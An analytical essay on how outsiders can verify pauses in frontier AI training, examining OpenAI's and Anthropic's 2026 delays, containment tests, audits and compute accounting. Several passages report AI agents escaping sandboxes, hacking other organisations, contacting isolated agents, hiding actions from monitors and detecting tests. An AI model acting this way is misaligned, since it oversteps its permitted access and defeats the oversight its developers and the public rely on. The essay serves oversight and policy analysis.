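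### Where comparisons with biology break down

The 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research is the favourite precedent for a pause in AI, but the scientists involved had much less to lose than AI companies do. Most worked at universities, relied on public grants and could publish on something else during the seven-month pause. NIH could enforce its later rules by withdrawing grants, which would have little effect on an AI company that gets billions from customers and investors. Berg warned in Nature in 2008 that scientists should deal with such concerns early, because it would be too late once corporate researchers dominated a field.

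Biologists could also build safety into the material they worked with. They could weaken a bacterium, then check in the laboratory whether it survived outside its special conditions. A model's refusals protect less, because anyone with the weights can train them away. Test results can also be less reliable for models than for bacteria, because some models can detect when they are being tested.

A virus can copy itself around the world without anyone's help, which no published image generator does. But working with a dangerous virus takes samples, equipment and skill, while a person with suitable hardware can run a copied model by following instructions. A ban on a biological experiment can therefore focus on a limited number of laboratories, while a ban on a software function has to reach everyone with a copy. This is why the EU can more easily discipline a large image company than an anonymous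 site using an open model.

The pace of change may matter most. A bird flu experiment that the government postponed in 2014 was much the same experiment in 2017, when the gain-of-function review ended. If an AI review took the same 38 months, the company would replace its flagship model several times in that period, and rivals would probably publish the weights of a model as capable as the one on hold. The model under review would be obsolete by the time the review ended.

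## Checking a delay and deciding when to resume

A hold of a few weeks won't outlast the model it covers, but it can end before anyone outside the company can check the hold. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, resumed on 1 October, and announced the restart on 23 October.

### What an outsider needs to know

To check a delay, an outsider needs to know the original date. Otherwise, a company that had always planned to start a training run in January could announce in November that it was waiting until January, and nobody outside could tell that its plans hadn't changed. The original date is convincing only if someone outside the company, such as an auditor, had a copy of the plan before the delay.

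The company also has to state exactly what it has stopped and what is continuing. "We have paused training" could mean one run or all of them, and staff might still be using a finished model. The company should list the work it will do during the delay, in countable terms, and the result that would allow it to resume. It should set this test in advance, as with a capability threshold.

Someone outside the company also has to be able to see all of this and say publicly if they disagree. The public can compare a company's promise with its later announcements but can't see which jobs are running in a data centre.

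The developer of the flaw-finding model could fit its plan on one page. The plan might move the release from 1 March to 1 June, allow staff to use the model to find flaws but not to build its successor, and set a goal of having maintainers repair the 120 most important flaws. An outside security firm would keep the plan, retest the repaired programs and report every month. If maintainers had repaired only 25 flaws by the end of March, they would be on course to repair 75 by 1 June, and the developer would still have two months to hire more help.

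### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

The pauses of 2026 followed incidents in which AI agents reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems, often during tests of their hacking ability. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

In August OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results on tasks) for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. The company had said that this run would wait for more evidence of alignment, but that condition is easy to meet, because even a weak new result is more evidence. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the time, as Axios reported, so outsiders had no settled standard for judging the restart.

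The September pause was wider. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it covered reinforcement learning and internal inference (running the finished models inside the company). OpenAI resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days. That puts the start on 20 September, the day an agent got around its network restrictions during training.

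OpenAI used those days to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of the isolated environments in which it trains and tests models. In some experiments the agents escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be cut off from. They exploited previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. The company then repaired the software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

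Outsiders can check at least one result, a flaw the agents found in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The flaw could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that Brotli's maintainers had fixed the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. After OpenAI told them about the danger, they released updates and published a record of the flaw.

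OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Agents might still find a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. The containment tests are evidence that OpenAI had become better at confining a misbehaving model, but they don't show that its models misbehaved less. Containment was the right thing to test first because an escape had prompted the pause.

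The public evidence for resuming came mainly from OpenAI. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year. They found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the repairs. The findings show that a company can miss serious problems in its own monitoring, and OpenAI relied on its monitoring when it said that agents couldn't easily leave unseen. Because the review took place before the resumption was announced, it doesn't show that OpenAI restarted with those weaknesses in place.

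The September pause therefore had a clear cause, and OpenAI did relevant work during it. But outsiders did not learn that training had resumed until 22 days later, so they could not question the evidence beforehand.

### Anthropic's summer pauses

For several weeks over the summer, Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and the use of its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Stopping the tests removed a hazard, since some of the break-ins had happened during such tests, but it also cut off evidence the company needs to decide whether a model is safe to release. Anyone checking such a pause should ask whether the company released models in the meantime that it would normally have tested more.

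Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the companies' temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

Proving that such controls work is hard because the failures are rare. KTVU reported that Anthropic had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. If each break-in came from a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000. A statistical rule of thumb holds that after *n* independent runs without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Anthropic would therefore need about 141,000 runs without a break-in just to show, with that confidence, that the new rate was below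 the old one.

Testers can learn faster by making failure more likely, as OpenAI did when it told agents to escape. Engineers can also look for the cause directly. For example, Axios reported that Anthropic's models had accidentally received internet access, and engineers can check network settings without waiting for another break-in.

### What Anthropic announced in November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several delays in his second essay on pacing. In the best known, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a very large dataset. Amodei said the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted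 the decision. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. It had found that its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, weren't yet good enough for more capable models. Finally, it had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

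| What Anthropic delayed | What would end the delay | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | Satisfactory progress on safety and security, in January at the earliest | Smaller-scale research |
| General release of new frontier models | Better misuse classifiers | Sales of models already released |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, with stronger monitoring and controls | Limited internal use |
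| Use of each new frontier model to improve its successors | 14 days | Safety work |

Anthropic's six-week delay applied to a training run, while its hold on a model's public release depended on the classifiers and had no announced date. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) combined the two, reporting that the release delay gave Anthropic six more weeks to develop protections.

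Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes what Anthropic was doing during the delay. The company had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to move more research into similar environments. It was also replacing outside software with its own, improving its training data, and checking whether new training methods would make models harder to monitor before it adopted those methods.

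Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. A better measure would be to hire a team of attackers to try to steal a dummy set of weights before and after the fixes, and compare how far they get.

If the staff moves last, they were a real sacrifice for Anthropic. But people who work on pretraining have less to do while a big run is on hold, so some of them may have been easy to spare. Anthropic could address this doubt by reporting, a few months after training resumes, how many have stayed in their new jobs.

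### The sceptics' case

The blog Tech Trenches asked how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened. Outsiders had not seen the original November date and would not see the day training started. Anthropic would also decide for itself when its security and alignment were good enough. Freedom Bunker reported that Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer signs off on the risk assessment before a more powerful training run.

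"November to January" is also vague. If the delay was exactly six weeks, the run was due no earlier than 20 November, since otherwise it would have started before January. It would then have been at most ten days late when Amodei announced the delay. But if Anthropic had planned to start on 1 November and now starts on 31 January, the delay is 13 weeks. Publishing the original date would settle this and would be unlikely to help a thief or a rival now.

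Careful investors could already have known about the delay, because Anthropic wrote in its 26 October share prospectus that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights better against theft. Tech Trenches pointed out that Anthropic presented the delay as a business risk before its shares went on sale and as an example of safety leadership 11 days after trading began. Anthropic had also kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. A critic quoted by Freedom Bunker accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the lateness as restraint.

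*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the announcement on the forum LessWrong. A reader there suggested that the pause might be part of a normal cycle, because Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would now be using its computers for the later stages of their training anyway.

The prospectus helps both Anthropic and its critics. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal action, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something. Anthropic is also unlikely to have invented the delay for Amodei's essay, since it had disclosed the delay five weeks earlier. But the prospectus doesn't show whether safety was the only reason, or whether the new computing clusters, for example, would have been late anyway. The stated purpose also widened between October and November, from protecting the weights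 to protecting them and improving alignment.

Another LessWrong reader argued that a fake pause would be risky because an employee would expose it. This is plausible for a crude lie, such as secretly training the model in December, because many people would have to take part. The argument applies less well to a lenient decision in January, when staff might honestly disagree about whether the standard had been met.

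The rise in the share price on the day of the announcement is very weak evidence about what the delay cost, though Tech Trenches also took it as evidence that investors saw no cost. The shares rose about 7 percent that morning and 15.9 percent by the close, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches acknowledged, and investors had been able to read about the delay since October.

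### The objection that weeks are too short

Even if Anthropic proved every date, Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would still think the delay far too short for the danger they have in mind. They believe that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they think the United States would probably need an international agreement.

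They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland expects Anthropic's delay to gain two or three days, which is very little by comparison. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research would make up for some of the delay, though far from all of it.

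Amodei also wrote in September that slowing AI enough to gain "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested his later proposal for a compulsory wait before companies use new models in research. They found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, a third of the one-year gain Amodei mentioned. They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their result doesn't independently support Lifland's.

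This objection would be decisive if Anthropic had claimed that six weeks would make superintelligence safe, but its stated aims were more modest. Better protecting the weights is a reasonable use of six weeks because engineers can build a more secure cluster in a limited time, and they need to finish before the training produces a model worth stealing. The delay serves that purpose whether it postpones superintelligence by two days or by forty.

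The objection is much stronger for alignment. If nobody knows how to find out what goals the next model will have, six weeks probably won't change that, and a strict test would keep the run on hold long after January. Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, and says the company would stop if it concluded otherwise. Lifland thinks we are years from knowing how to check a model's goals. Starting the run on time would fit Amodei's view, but it would not address Lifland's concern unless Anthropic also published alignment evidence he could examine.

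### Checks on offer

Anthropic has already brought in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. CyberScoop names METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Someone in that position could read the original training plan, see which jobs were running and ask engineers what had changed. METR worked at Anthropic until 29 October, three days after the company filed the prospectus that disclosed the delay, so METR's staff may have been there when the company decided to delay. But METR was studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and confirming the delay would have been a separate task.

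Access is useful to the public only if the evaluator can report what it finds. Anthropic's redactions to METR's review partly prevented this. Some redactions are reasonable, since a description of a security weakness can help an attacker. A contract could still guarantee the evaluator the right to publish facts that don't help attackers, such as the original date, whether the run had started and whether the company had met its own test. The contract should also stop the company from dismissing an evaluator over an unwelcome finding.

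Companies also publish risk reports, which explain the dangers they have found and what they have done about them. Anthropic's reports and model cards run to hundreds of pages. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) points to Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", and notes that a long report isn't necessarily complete. For a delay, a short report with fixed headings would be more useful, because readers would notice if the company left a section blank.

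In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that frontier training should continue only with a safety case, so a run would stay on hold if the company couldn't make one. Because the model wouldn't be finished, the company would have to begin with forecasts and tests of its own security, then test saved copies at set points during the run and stop if one proved more dangerous than expected. OpenAI's break-out tests in September would have supplied the containment part of such a case.

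The value of a safety case depends on the judgement of the person reviewing it. Lifland's group thinks disputes over these judgements are unavoidable because so little is known about how to measure the risks. It would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which an inspector can measure. CyberScoop reported that Amodei is open to such limits but more enthusiastic about blocking models that lack matching safeguards, because that gives companies a reason to make their models safer. He suggested that Congress could empower a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to decide when a pause is warranted.

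A limit on computing power is easier to check than a safety case, but unlike a safety case, it stays the same whether the companies' safety work succeeds or fails. For a targeted delay, a company can use a safety case to decide when to end the delay, and records of computing use to show that it complied until then.

Such records can show fairly reliably whether a large training run took place. The amount of computation available for a run is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by each chip's speed, the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and the time. Suppose a company has 50,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve 40 percent of that. In six weeks, or about 3.6 million seconds, they can perform about

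50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.6 million = 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

If the postponed run needs 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the company could have completed it in secret. But if an auditor confirms that other jobs used 95 percent of the computing capacity, only 0.36 × 10²⁵ operations remain unexplained, about 7 percent of what the run needs.

The auditor would need to inspect a sample of the jobs, because a company could label part of the forbidden run as something else. The auditor would also need a complete list of the company's data centres. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider's bills are a useful second record. An audit like this could answer the LessWrong reader's question about what Anthropic's computers were doing in December, but it couldn't show whether the next model would be safe.

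### Signs of a failing delay

A company can undermine a delay by changing the test for resuming after seeing some results. OpenAI had a good reason to rewrite its framework in August, since most of it dated from 2023. But when a company revises a standard during a delay, it should also report how the model does under the old version. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the model improved or the company lowered the standard. A delay can also become a ban if the test gets stricter each time the developer is about to pass it.

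Missing progress reports are another warning sign. In a three-month hold, one late report may mean only that people are busy, but by the time two are missing, most of the hold is over. Reports can also be too vague to help. A company could truthfully write "We continue to strengthen our safeguards" whether it had repaired one flaw or a thousand.

Rivals may catch up during a delay. Freedom Bunker reported that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released by the Chinese company Moonshot on 4 November, scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one general index. How much this matters depends on the reason for the delay. If a developer is withholding a capability to prevent misuse, a rival's model undermines the delay only if it is an adequate substitute for that capability, which a general index can't show. If Anthropic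 is postponing a training run until it can protect the weights, it still has the same reason to finish securing them, though its investors may become less patient.

The clearest sign that a delay has failed is that the company resumes without new evidence. If it restarts when the original deadline arrives, outsiders can't tell whether it fixed the problem or only waited for the date. Anthropic could avoid this in January by publishing its security and alignment test results from before and after the delay, and by letting an embedded evaluator confirm them. It could also ask an outside body to repeat an earlier test. In late July, according to Freedom Bunker, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI could run the same test on a model trained with Anthropic's improved methods before the company commits its largest cluster to the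 next model.
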